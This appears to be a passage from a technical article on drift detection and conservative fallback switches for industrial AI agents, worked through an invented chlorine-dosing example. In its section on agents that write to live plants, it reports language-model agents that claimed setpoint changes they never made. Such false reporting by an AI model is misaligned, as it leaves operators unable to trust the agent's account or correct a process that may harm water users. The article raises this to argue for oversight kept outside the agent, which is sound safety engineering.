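# Conservative fallback modes and alerts for industrial AI agents when sensor readings drift

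## Industrial AI agents, drifting sensors and the idea of a safety switch

Industrial AI agents are programs that read data from a physical process and use a learned model to decide how to change the settings of the equipment that runs it. They depend entirely on sensors for information about the process, and sensors lose calibration. Sensor drift is a slowly growing error in a measurement, which can occur even when the true quantity has not changed. An agent that acts on a drifting reading can gradually push a healthy process towards harm while every number on the operator's screen looks normal. One safeguard is a safety switch, a rule run outside the agent that moves the process into a more cautious mode and notifies people when readings stop being credible.

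### The control loop and the layers around it

In automatic control, a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or pump makes the correction. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. The usual controller is the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) attributes the PID controller's dominance in industry to its simplicity, robustness and low cost.

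The example throughout is an invented water works. The works adds chlorine to kill germs, and some chlorine must remain in the water to protect it on the way to the tap. Reactions with organic matter and other substances consume 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L). The target for the remaining chlorine (the chlorine level) is also 1.0 mg/L, so the normal dose is 2.0 mg/L. A conventional controller runs the dosing pump and holds the dose at a setpoint. An AI agent gives the controller that setpoint. It reads the chlorine level from an analyser and chooses the dose that should keep the measured level at 1.0 mg/L. Readings between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L, the tolerance band, count as normal.

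Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly draw it as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, puts sensors and actuators at level 0. Level 1 holds the local controllers, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers that run fixed control programs. Operators monitor and control the process from supervisory systems at level 2. Site-wide systems and business networks are at higher levels.

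Industrial plants are protected in layers. The conventional controller handles ordinary disturbances. If the process strays further, an alarm calls an operator, who can change a setpoint or take manual control. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system that brings the plant to a safe state if the other layers fail, for instance by closing a fuel valve. The SIS has its own sensors and logic, so that one faulty instrument cannot disable both control and protection. It acts only when the process nears a dangerous state, so it does not help against an error that stays inside the normal range for weeks. It also depends on the plant having a safe state, and a waterworks has no obvious one.

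### Where an agent sits

A learned model can attach to this stack at several points. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four options for heating and ventilation in buildings. The model can tune the settings of an existing PID controller, replace that controller, work with a controller that plans ahead using a physical model, or choose the setpoints and schedules that a conventional controller follows. The chlorine agent does the last of these. This arrangement is attractive because the conventional controller keeps running and engineers can restore the old setpoint.

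Two quite different technologies are called agents. A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy, a mapping from plant states to actions, by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. In operation, it outputs numbers at fixed intervals. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the agent picks one of three settings for each of four devices (two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store), which makes at most 81 combinations. Its choices overwrite the rules stored on the PLC, while local control of pumps and valves continues unchanged.

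A language-model agent receives a goal and a written description of the plant, calls software tools to fetch readings or request changes, and reports what it has done. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, gave such agents a plant description of about 45,000 characters, including the known faults of each sensor. Their plant dries air for a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, and the staff do not rely on the chamber's humidity sensor because it reads high. A language model can take a written warning like that into account, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent can use only the kinds of input it was trained on. But the description includes only faults that somebody has already found, so it would not mention a sensor that began to drift unnoticed last month.

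### How far agents may write to a live plant

Most agents in industry only advise. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026), two practitioners at an engineering firm, place most deployments in the earliest phase, where the agent watches the data, flags anomalies and perhaps recommends a different maintenance schedule, and an operator decides. They regard agents that rewrite control logic without a person as a longer-term prospect. Even then, they expect human oversight to stay in hazardous plants, because models that work well in the normal range can break down at physical extremes. They base this on their own judgement rather than a survey. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research literature, also finds industrial applications at an early stage, often tied to predefined workflows and weak in process control. At least one vendor is cautious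 too. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by the software firm HighByte, quotes the firm's technology chief on its fully autonomous mode: "I don't think we're totally ready for it." That product configures data connections, which is less risky than running a process.

The published cases of agents that write to equipment come mainly from research installations. In Darmstadt, the reinforcement-learning agent ran the real heating network for three days and kept it stable, but did worse than the rules it replaced. The shortfall from the target temperature was 3.5 K, compared with 1.1 K under the rules, and energy cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3. In simulation, the agent had been cheaper, at 7.2 cents compared with 8.8. The comparison between the real runs is rough because they started from different conditions. Lademann and colleagues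 count very few real deployments in industrial energy systems. The true number could be higher, since firms that run agents in production may have little reason to publish.

Joo and Kim let language-model agents change one setpoint per run on their live plant. In 12 of 14 runs, the agents brought the humidity or temperature into its target band. Fixed software outside the agent checked every command and refused 25 of 61. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. The agents had not been told these limits in advance and learned them from the refusals, so the number of refusals does not measure recklessness. More troubling, in at least four runs an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one of these runs, the agent issued no commands for over three hours while reporting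 five changes, four of them with confirming values.

Other agents build the control software. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents write and install a sorting program on a laboratory workstation, within permissions people had set. For chlorine, the closest system to the invented works is a simulation. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), learned controllers dose a simulated pipe network at five stations, using chlorine levels at 17 points and flows in two pipes. The simulation covers three days in five-minute steps, and its objectives include reducing infection risk, cost and breaches of the chlorine limits.

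### Three causes of the same reading

Suppose the chlorine agent has commanded the normal dose of 2.0 mg/L, its model predicts a level of 1.0, and the analyser shows 1.2. At least three things could explain the difference between the prediction and the reading.

- Sensor drift: the analyser has lost its calibration and reads 0.2 mg/L too high.
- A real change in the process: the river carries less organic matter than usual, so the water consumes only 0.8 mg/L.
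- Model drift, a loss of accuracy in the agent's model because the plant or its data have changed since training: the works has switched to a chlorine solution one-tenth stronger than the old one, and the same pump rate now delivers 2.2 mg/L.

| Cause | Dose delivered (mg/L) | Consumed (mg/L) | True level (mg/L) | Reading (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
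| Sensor drift | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Real change in the process | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model drift | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A drifting analyser needs recalibration, a change in the river calls for a lower dose, and an outdated model needs retraining. If an agent mistakes sensor drift for a change in the river, it cuts the dose to 1.8 mg/L, and the true level falls to 0.8 while the display returns to a normal-looking 1.0. Telling these cases apart requires information independent of the analyser, such as a sample tested by hand.

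These categories can overlap. CISA attributes model drift to data that the training set did not represent, and notes that changes to the production process can cause it. A change in the river that lasts longer than any in the agent's training data is therefore both a real change and a cause of model drift. The surroundings can also cause measurement errors. Krans and Idzikowski describe a factory hall where staff treat temperature fluctuations as a comfort issue, although they can disturb the measurements on which product quality depends. Doubtful readings can also have abrupt effects. At the Korean plant, relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, the range in which the plant mostly operates, and a humidity reading held at 0% once triggered a cascade of equipment stops.

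### The safety switch as a stored rule

The research plants in Darmstadt and Korea each had a safeguard outside the agent. In Darmstadt, the PLC restores the old rules whenever the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production, and returns control to the agent once the temperature is back in range. The Korean software checks that a command changes a permitted setpoint, stays within the permitted range, does not come too soon after a change made by a person, and does not move the plant too far or too fast. As described, neither safeguard tests whether a reading is correct. If the Darmstadt sensor read 5 °C low, the tank could reach 88 °C while the display showed 83 °C, and the PLC would not restore the old rules. In Korea, a small, permitted command based on a false humidity reading would also pass every check.

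A safety switch closes this gap by checking whether the reading itself is credible. The simplest version is a macro, a stored instruction that runs automatically. If a reading leaves its tolerance band, the macro changes the mode and notifies someone. At the invented works, it would remove the agent's control of the dose and message the operator on duty if the analyser read below 0.8 or above 1.2 mg/L. The rule belongs outside the agent because the agent's decisions depend on the suspect reading and, as the Korean runs showed, a language-model agent can give a false account of its actions.

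The phrase "safety-switch macro" has no settled literature, but engineers have older names for much the same thing. An interlock is logic that blocks or forces an action while some condition holds, such as preventing a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed. An override lets a second controller take over an actuator from the one normally in charge. A decision module chooses between a complex controller and a simple, trusted one. It is the closest to the safety switch, which also sends a message to a person.

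The one-line macro leaves most of the engineering unsaid. A working arrangement needs:

1. a detector that can tell a credible reading from a drifting one;
2. a switching point far enough from the hard limits, the true values beyond which harm or a legal breach follows, for the cautious mode still to work;
3. logic for entering that mode, holding it and leaving it, so that the plant does not flip back and forth;
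4. the conservative mode itself, with less authority for the agent and usually a simpler fallback controller in charge;
5. in some designs, a language-model agent that proposes a recovery before the fallback takes over;
6. an alert that reaches a person who can act on it, and a way to hand over control;
7. provision for many plants switching at once, and for someone falsifying the readings;
8. tests, and compliance with the standards and laws that apply.

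### The hard limits for chlorine

The example takes 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L as its hard limits. Both figures come from US drinking-water rules, and both carry conditions there.

The lower limit applies to waterworks that draw on surface water, or on groundwater under its direct influence. According to *Disinfection*, a section of the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the federal code, as it stood in August 2026, the disinfectant left in water entering the distribution system may not be below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. Waterworks that do not filter their water must also have either backup equipment with its own power supply and alarm, or an interlock that automatically stops delivery whenever the level is under 0.2 mg/L. But a state can prohibit the automatic shut-off and require the backup equipment where cutting off the water would put health at unreasonable risk or interfere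 with firefighting.

The Environmental Protection Agency's part of the federal code sets an upper limit of 4.0 mg/L for chlorine (EPA, 2009). Compliance is based on a running annual average, which the works computes each quarter from monthly averages, so a single high reading is not a violation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2007). Later copies of the two provisions, J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024) and J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements*, agree with them. A works may also exceed the maximum for as long as public health requires it (EPA, 2014). Treating both the lower and upper numbers as limits that the true level may never cross is therefore stricter than the law. The law's time scale is hours for low chlorine and a year for high chlorine, which suggests that a brief excess is less serious than a brief shortage.

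In this example, the true chlorine level equals the dose minus what the water consumes, although real consumption varies with temperature, time and the dose itself. At a consumption of 1.0 mg/L, the level stays within the hard limits for any dose from 1.2 to 5.0 mg/L. A dose of zero leaves the water unprotected, and a pump that can deliver more than 5.0 mg/L pushes the level above the upper limit at full output. If consumption rises to 2.0 mg/L, the safe range shifts to 2.2 to 6.0 mg/L, and the normal dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves no chlorine at all. Neither switching the pump off nor turning it fully on therefore works as a cautious mode, and a dose fixed in advance is safe only while consumption stays roughly the same.

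## How drift is detected, and why a tolerance band alone can miss it

The simplest safety switch triggers when the chlorine reading leaves the band from 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L. If the analyser drifts, the switch may never trigger, because the agent adjusts the dose to keep the reading at 1.0 mg/L. Detecting drift therefore requires testing some other quantity, and every candidate has a weakness.

### How feedback hides the error

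Suppose the analyser begins to read 0.02 mg/L higher each day. Each day, the agent lowers the dose by 0.02 mg/L and the reading returns to 1.0 mg/L.

| Day | Sensor error (mg/L) | Reading (mg/L) | True level (mg/L) | Dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

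By day 40 the water is at the lower hard limit, but the displayed reading has not changed because the feedback loop adjusts the dose to offset the drift. With a constant dose of 2.0, the same drift would have pushed the reading to 1.22 on day 11, and the band would have caught it.

Any controller that drives a measurement to its setpoint can hide sensor drift. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) models the measured current of an electrolyzer, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, as the true current plus a sensor fault plus noise. If the control law ignores the fault, the measured current converges to the setpoint but the true current does not. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback weakens the visible effect of faults in general, which makes them harder to detect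 in a closed loop. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, adds that a loop can redistribute the signs of a fault as well as mask them.

At the water works, the sign of the fault has moved to the dose, which is down from 2.0 to 1.4 by day 30. Someone who watched the dose would have seen a steady fall. But the dose also falls when the river carries less organic matter, and then it should. The arithmetic of the example makes the ambiguity exact:

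reading = dose − consumption + sensor error

and therefore

dose − reading = consumption − sensor error.

On day 30 the left side is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4. This fits both a consumption of 1.0 with a sensor error of 0.6 and a consumption of 0.4 with no sensor error. No calculation using only the dose and the reading can separate these cases. Distinguishing them requires another measurement or an assumption about how fast rivers and sensors usually change.

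Some researchers look for signs of trouble in how the loop behaves over time. According to *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), a controller that keeps restoring its equilibrium can conceal gradual change until instability is close, but the system should first recover more slowly from small disturbances, which a monitor can look for. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) tested a stability measure on a drone whose motion sensor had a slowly growing bias. The measure crossed its threshold an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight path became visibly unstable, when the median position error was still under 0.12 m and the ordinary residuals looked normal. These methods are less useful for chlorine, because a constant offset in the analyser does not bring the loop closer to instability. On day 30 the loop recovers from a disturbance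 as quickly as on day 0, but it returns to the wrong chlorine level.

### Four tests on a daily laboratory sample

The most direct outside check is a sample that a technician takes by hand and measures in the laboratory. Let d(t) be the analyser's reading on day t minus the laboratory result. With the drift above, d(t) = 0.02t. Assume that the difference normally scatters around zero with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.05 mg/L. Four common tests work as follows.

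- Fixed band: signal when d(t) is above 0.2 or below −0.2.
- Three-sigma limit, also called a Shewhart chart: signal when d(t) is more than 3σ = 0.15 from zero.
- Exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA): compute z(t) = λd(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1), starting from zero, and signal when z(t) is more than Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero. The weight λ sets how quickly old data fade. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 0.049.
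- Cumulative sum (CUSUM): compute C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + d(t) − k), starting from zero, and signal when C(t) exceeds h. The allowance k is 0.025 and the threshold h is 0.25. A mirror-image sum covers an analyser that reads low.

The first two tests check each day separately. CUSUM and EWMA also include earlier days, so a run of small differences in the same direction adds up. On day 1 the difference of 0.02 is smaller than the CUSUM allowance, so the sum stays at zero. From day 2 to day 6 the differences exceed the allowance by 0.015, 0.035, 0.055, 0.075 and 0.095, and on day 6 the sum reaches 0.275 and crosses the threshold. The EWMA rises from 0.046 on day 5 to 0.061 on day 6 and also signals that day.

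| Test | Signal at 0.02 mg/L per day | True level then (mg/L) | Signal at 0.002 mg/L per day | Average samples between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band, ±0.2 | day 11 | 0.78 | day 101 | about 15,800 |
| Three-sigma, ±0.15 | day 8 | 0.84 | day 76 | 370 |
| EWMA | day 6 | 0.88 | day 29 | 465 |
| CUSUM | day 6 | 0.88 | day 28 | 465 |

The signal days are calculated without noise, so real ones would scatter around them. For the fast drift, the choice of test matters little because the true level is far above 0.2 by the time any of the four signals. Using past readings helps a test more when the drift is slower. When the drift is ten times slower, the CUSUM takes 28 days to signal and the band takes 101.

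E. S. Page published the CUSUM in 1954, and Roberts introduced the EWMA chart in 1959, according to the course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The international standard *Control charts* has a part on the CUSUM.

Tests that detect drift faster than the band also give more false alarms. The last column of the table shows each test's in-control run length, which is the average number of samples before a perfect sensor differs from the laboratory by enough to set off the test. The figures for the last three tests come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter whose settings, in units of σ, match those used here. With one sample a day, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 15 months and the three-sigma limit about once a year. The band is 4σ wide on each side, so normal noise would cross it roughly once in 43 years. Having so few false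 alarms is a good reason to use a band, since each one takes some of the operators' attention, but the same width makes the band slow to detect drift.

Lowering a threshold detects drift sooner but can make false alarms much more frequent. Cutting the CUSUM threshold from 0.25 to 0.15 would reveal the fast drift on day 5 instead of day 6, but a standard approximation puts the average time between false alarms at about 60 days instead of 465. Switching from a three-sigma limit to a CUSUM detects small errors sooner and also makes false alarms less frequent. For a sudden, lasting shift of one σ, the chapter gives an average delay of 44 samples for the three-sigma limit and 10 for the CUSUM. The three-sigma limit is faster for large jumps, taking 2.0 samples to detect a shift of three σ while the CUSUM takes 2.6, so engineers often run both.

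If an analyser drifts by 0.02 mg/L and then stops, the CUSUM does not accumulate the error, because it stays below the allowance. This is deliberate, since errors that small do no harm here. Just after a recalibration, when a botched adjustment is most likely, the works can start the sum at half the threshold instead of zero. This head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-σ shift from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

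### When the errors are not independent

The run lengths above assume that each day's error is independent of the next. Knoth (2024) states in *Statistical Process Control*, the manual for the software that produced them, that it covers independent, normally distributed data. Plant data seldom meet these conditions. An analyser that reads slightly high on a warm afternoon will probably still read high an hour later, and a CUSUM adds up these persistent errors just as it adds up drift.

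If each error keeps half of the previous one and adds fresh noise, the variance of a long average is three times what independent errors of the same size would give. False alarms are then much more frequent than the table lists. Faster sampling makes them more frequent still. Even with independent errors, a test that gives a false alarm every 465 samples gives one about every eight hours when run once a minute, and minute-by-minute errors are far from independent. The works can sample less often, set its thresholds from a long record that includes the slow swings, or fit a model of how each error depends on earlier ones and test only what the model fails to predict. The last option needs care, because a model that keeps learning from recent errors will learn the drift too.

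In practice, chlorine checks are cruder than this. *Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009), the US Environmental Protection Agency's procedure for online chlorine analysers, calls for a hand sample at least every seven days. The analyser must agree with the sample to within 0.1 mg/L or 15%, whichever is larger. In the example, a sample on day 7 shows a true level of 0.86 mg/L and a gap of 0.14 mg/L, so the analyser just fails the tolerance of 0.13 mg/L. If the weekly sample had fallen on day 6, the gap of 0.12 mg/L would have passed, and the next sample would have come on day 13, with the true level at 0.74 mg/L, which is still comfortable. As long as someone takes the samples, a weekly check against a simple tolerance is enough for drift at this speed.

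Wendelken and colleagues also recommend an extra sample when the analyser drifts gradually up or down and nobody expects the chlorine to change, and one as soon as possible after an unexpected change of 50% or more. This advice suits a plant with a steady dose. With an agent in control, the reading shows no gradual drift, so neither condition would arise in the 40 days of the example. A plant that lets an agent control its dosing would also have to watch the dose for unexplained trends.

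### Duplicate sensors and voting

Between hand samples, the plant needs an automatic comparison, and the obvious choice is to use a second analyser. If the two readings differ by more than a tolerance, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, show the danger of automation that doesn't compare sensors when it could. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down when that angle seemed too large, read only one of them on any flight. In its 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated by about 21 degrees, and it listed the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors. The fault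 was a fixed offset, not drift, but a comparison with the sensor on the other side of the nose would have exposed it before the end of take-off.

With three sensors, a plant can also decide which readings to trust. In two-out-of-three voting, the control system accepts a value that at least two sensors support within the tolerance. Taking the middle of the three readings has much the same effect. If one of three chlorine analysers drifts by 0.02 a day, the middle reading stays accurate and the true level stays near 1.0. With a tolerance of 0.2, the system detects the drifting analyser on day 11.

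Voting fails when sensors drift together. Suppose the same film of deposits grows on all three analysers, and each reads a further 0.02 too high every day. Their readings agree, so the agent follows them, and the true level is 0.4 on day 30, as before. If only two drift together, the result is worse in one way, because by day 11 the voting logic rejects the third analyser, which is the only accurate one.

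Suppose each of three analysers has a 1% chance of drifting badly within a month. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same month is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. If one failure in ten instead comes from a shared cause that affects all three at once, that cause alone contributes 0.1%, and the total rises to about 0.12%, four times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth analyser of the same type would hardly reduce this risk. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the beta factor, and it usually determines how much redundant sensors help.

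Chlorine analysers can share many sources of error. They may draw from the same sample line, use reagent from the same batch, or have been calibrated against the same faulty standard. Wendelken and colleagues note that one common type, which measures an electric current, responds to changes in pH, flow and temperature, although its design usually compensates for them. Another type uses DPD, a chemical that changes colour with chlorine, and has the same interferences as a manual DPD test. High concentrations of monochloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, can produce a false reading of free chlorine in these tests, so an analyser and a laboratory sample could agree and both be wrong. Ozone and other strong oxidising agents interfere with every method for measuring free chlorine.

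The usual remedy is to use sensors that work on different principles, sit in different places and have different maintenance schedules. The same reasoning applies to the reference. In the EPA procedure, the solution that independently checks the hand test has to come from a different source than the solutions used to calibrate it, or at least from a different lot. Before adjusting an analyser to match a hand sample, the operator must look for a fault in the analyser and then confirm the hand test against a known standard. Otherwise, a bad test kit would lead the operator to miscalibrate a good instrument.

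### Estimates from the physics of the plant

A plant can also check a sensor against a mass balance, a calculation of how much chlorine should remain. At the normal consumption, that is the dose minus 1.0 mg/L. The residual, the difference between the reading and this estimate, is

r = reading − (dose − 1.0).

On day t of the drift, the reading is 1.0 and the dose is 2.0 − 0.02t, so r is 0.02t. The mass balance recovers the sensor error exactly, without a second analyser or a laboratory, but only if consumption has not changed. If the river becomes cleaner and consumption falls to 0.8, the agent correctly lowers the dose to 1.8, and r is 0.2, the same as on day 10 of the drift.

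The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose the river warms in spring, so that chlorine consumption rises by 0.02 mg/L a day while the analyser drifts upward at the same rate. The two effects cancel, so the reading stays at 1.0 and the agent leaves the dose at 2.0. The residual stays at zero, but on day 30 the true level is again 0.4. A dosing pump that delivers a little less each day would hide the drift in the same way. An instrument that measures organic matter in the river would let the works update its figure for consumption, and weighing the chlorine tank would show how much the pump delivers. Both of these added measurements can also drift.

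More elaborate plants use an observer, a model that runs alongside the process. It predicts the next reading from its last estimate and the latest control action, then corrects the estimate by a fraction K of the residual. The correction keeps the model close to the plant, but it also makes the estimate follow slow sensor errors. Suppose the sensor drifts by 0.02 mg/L a day and K = 0.5. Each day the agent cuts the dose by 0.02, and the observer predicts a fall in the reading that does not occur. The residual grows for a few days and then levels off at 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so it never reaches a three-sigma limit of 0.15. A CUSUM with the settings above would detect the drift, but only around day 20. The same leveling off could explain why the residuals in the drone experiment stayed within normal bounds as the sensor bias grew.

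When a system has many sensors, a statistical model can replace a physical one. Principal component analysis (PCA) learns from good data how readings normally move together and flags samples that break the pattern. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) added an artificial drift of 2.5 °C to one temperature sensor in two days of data from a heating and cooling system. Ordinary PCA flagged 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples (11%) and gave a usable detection only in the last tenth of the period. A version that combined several PCA models with knowledge of the equipment could find the fault on the first day. Because a drift starts near zero, both versions did worse on it than on a constant offset, even though the drift ended up larger.

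Sometimes the piping makes it possible to check one sensor against another. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning agent that controlled the chiller plants at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Every chiller feeds a common pipe, so when only one is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the pipe should show nearly the same temperature. In the recorded data, the two readings differed, and there was a sudden jump where somebody had recalibrated the chiller sensors. The check is imperfect because the sensors sit in slightly different places, and it works only while a single chiller is running.

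The same agent, retrained every day, learned to tolerate some miscalibration and in effect to correct for it. This was good for the energy bill, but it also means an agent can work around a faulty sensor without anyone noticing the fault until it becomes too large for the agent to correct or a technician repairs the sensor.

### Detectors from machine learning

Machine learning has its own detectors for models whose input data change after training. The field calls any change in the process that generates the data "concept drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, lists the observed process, the environment and the sensors as possible causes. The term thus covers sensor drift, real changes in the plant and whatever makes the agent's model outdated, so detecting concept drift alone does not identify which of them occurred.

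The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to the CUSUM. It adds up d(t) minus the average of all values so far, minus an allowance, and signals when the sum has risen more than a threshold above its lowest point. It uses the running average in place of a target value, which can delay detection of slow drift because the average follows the drift. With the allowance and threshold used above, and a record that begins on the day the drift begins, the test signals on day 11 instead of day 6. If a year of good data precedes the drift, the average barely moves and the test signals on day 6 again.

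ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and considers the ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the older data. In the original form, for values scaled between 0 and 1, the limit is

ε = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2],

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the parts, n is their total and δ sets the tolerated rate of false alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) compared detectors over many datasets, and ADWIN ranked highest at finding the true drift points. Two others, including a version of the EWMA chart, missed so many that some of the rankings had to leave them out.

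That result does not carry over to the laboratory comparison. With 30 daily samples cut in half and δ = 0.002, the formula gives a limit of 0.86. If the scale from 0 to 1 spans 1 mg/L, the averages of the two halves would have to differ by 0.86 mg/L for ADWIN to detect drift, but after 30 days of drift they differ by 0.30 mg/L. Because ADWIN makes almost no assumptions about the data, it needs large samples and suits streams with thousands of values. The works' minute-by-minute reading and dose are such streams, but the reading does not change, and a change in the dose has two possible explanations.

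Tests on the input distribution have the same problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two batches of data by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and needs no record of correct answers. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found a version of it well suited to detecting shifts in the average, in experiments with independent draws from a 100-dimensional normal distribution. Real sensor data are messier and not independent. The test can also miss drift in the chlorine sensor, because last month's readings and this month's both centre on 1.0.

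*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds are unworkable for industrial data whose statistics keep fluctuating. It instead divides the data into windows, measures how far they diverge, and judges new divergences against the distribution of earlier ones. This should reduce false alarms, but an adaptive threshold can come to accept slow drift as normal. For example, if a sensor drifts by 0.02 mg/L a day and its normal scatter is 0.05 mg/L, a scheme that compared each day with the day before would come to treat the daily change as ordinary. Comparing readings with a verified, fixed reference, such as the first week after calibration, avoids this problem, but the reference goes out of date when the seasons change.

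Another approach, widespread in the water industry, monitors the prediction errors of the agent's own model. However, *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) confirmed that a model's error is only loosely connected to drift. Tests on the data distribution, combined with knowledge of the pipe network, found leaks of all sizes with reasonable delays. In the chlorine example, a model that retrains every day learns the new relation between dose and reading, so its prediction error stays very small even though the display is wrong.

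*Breath-Dx* (2026), a collection of breath recordings made with an electronic nose to screen for disease, shows how strongly chemical sensors can drift. In one test, a model used only the raw sensor data to estimate on which of 71 days a recording was made, with a median error of two to three days. It relied mainly on shifts in the sensors' baseline. Changes in the room or in the mix of patients could also have helped it, so the result does not measure drift alone, and chlorine analysers may drift differently from breath sensors. Still, a diagnostic model trained on such data could easily learn to rely on signals that reflect the recording date rather than the disease.

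### Sensor, process or data path

Several groups have tried to identify what changed, as well as detect that something did. The most promising idea is to train a model to tell earlier data from later data, then check which inputs it depends on. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) applied this to a simulated water network with two artificial pressure-sensor faults, and located the faulty sensor by how important each sensor was to the model. *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (2023) extended the method to leaks and to sensor faults in power systems. The method works because a network has many sensors whose readings constrain one another. A leak disturbs the pressure at several points, while a broken gauge gives readings inconsistent with those of nearby sensors. A single analyser at the outlet of a works has no nearby sensors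 to compare it with, so the method doesn't suit it.

*Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study on chlorine, but its aim is to detect contamination. It uses chlorine sensors because many contaminants react with chlorine, so a shift in a sensor's calibration could look like contamination or conceal it. The method combines a neural network that learns the normal pattern with a two-threshold drift detector, and treats sensor offsets as drift and contamination as the anomaly. It outperformed the alternatives tested on two realistic water networks. However, an offset that appears at once is easier to detect than an error that grows by 0.02 mg/L a day while an agent makes corrections based on the readings.

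*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) adds faults in the path between instrument and operator, which the earlier table of causes left out. Software on that path may replace a value, zero it, lose it or send it again. Suppose a gateway at the works keeps repeating the last reading of 1.0. The agent leaves the dose alone whatever happens in the river, and the band, the EWMA and the CUSUM on the reading all raise no alarm. A check for unchanging readings finds this fault quickly, because a live analyser fluctuates in its last digit and a reading that is identical for an hour is almost certainly not a measurement.

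According to the same work, a wrong diagnosis can lead the plant to send a technician to a working sensor, let operators respond to a process change that never happened, or dismiss a real event. The third is the worst for the chlorine works, because if everyone blames a real fall in chlorine on the analyser, people drink unprotected water. A hand sample is still the cheapest way to tell these cases apart, but it takes time to collect and analyse, and the agent keeps dosing until the result comes back.

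## Setting the switching point early enough for the fallback to work

A conservative mode takes time to work, so the safety switch has to act while the true chlorine level is still well above the hard limit of 0.2 mg/L. A plant can still be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time. The last safe moment to brake depends on the speed, the distance and the brakes, and similar reasoning gives a switching point for chlorine.

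### From the hard limit to the switching point

Suppose the dosing pump begins to fail, and the true level falls by 0.01 mg/L per minute however high the agent sets the dose. The conservative mode starts a standby pump. Up to 5 minutes pass before the safety switch next checks the reading, the changeover takes another 5, and the properly dosed water needs 20 minutes to reach the analyser. The total delay is 30 minutes, during which the level falls by 0.3 mg/L. To stay at or above 0.2, the true level must be at least 0.5 when the delay begins. The switch has only the analyser's reading to go by, and that could be 0.1 too high, so the reading must be at least 0.6. In general:

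lower switching point = hard limit + sensor error + (fastest rate of fall × total delay)

For the failing pump, this gives 0.2 + 0.1 + (0.01 × 30) = 0.6 mg/L.

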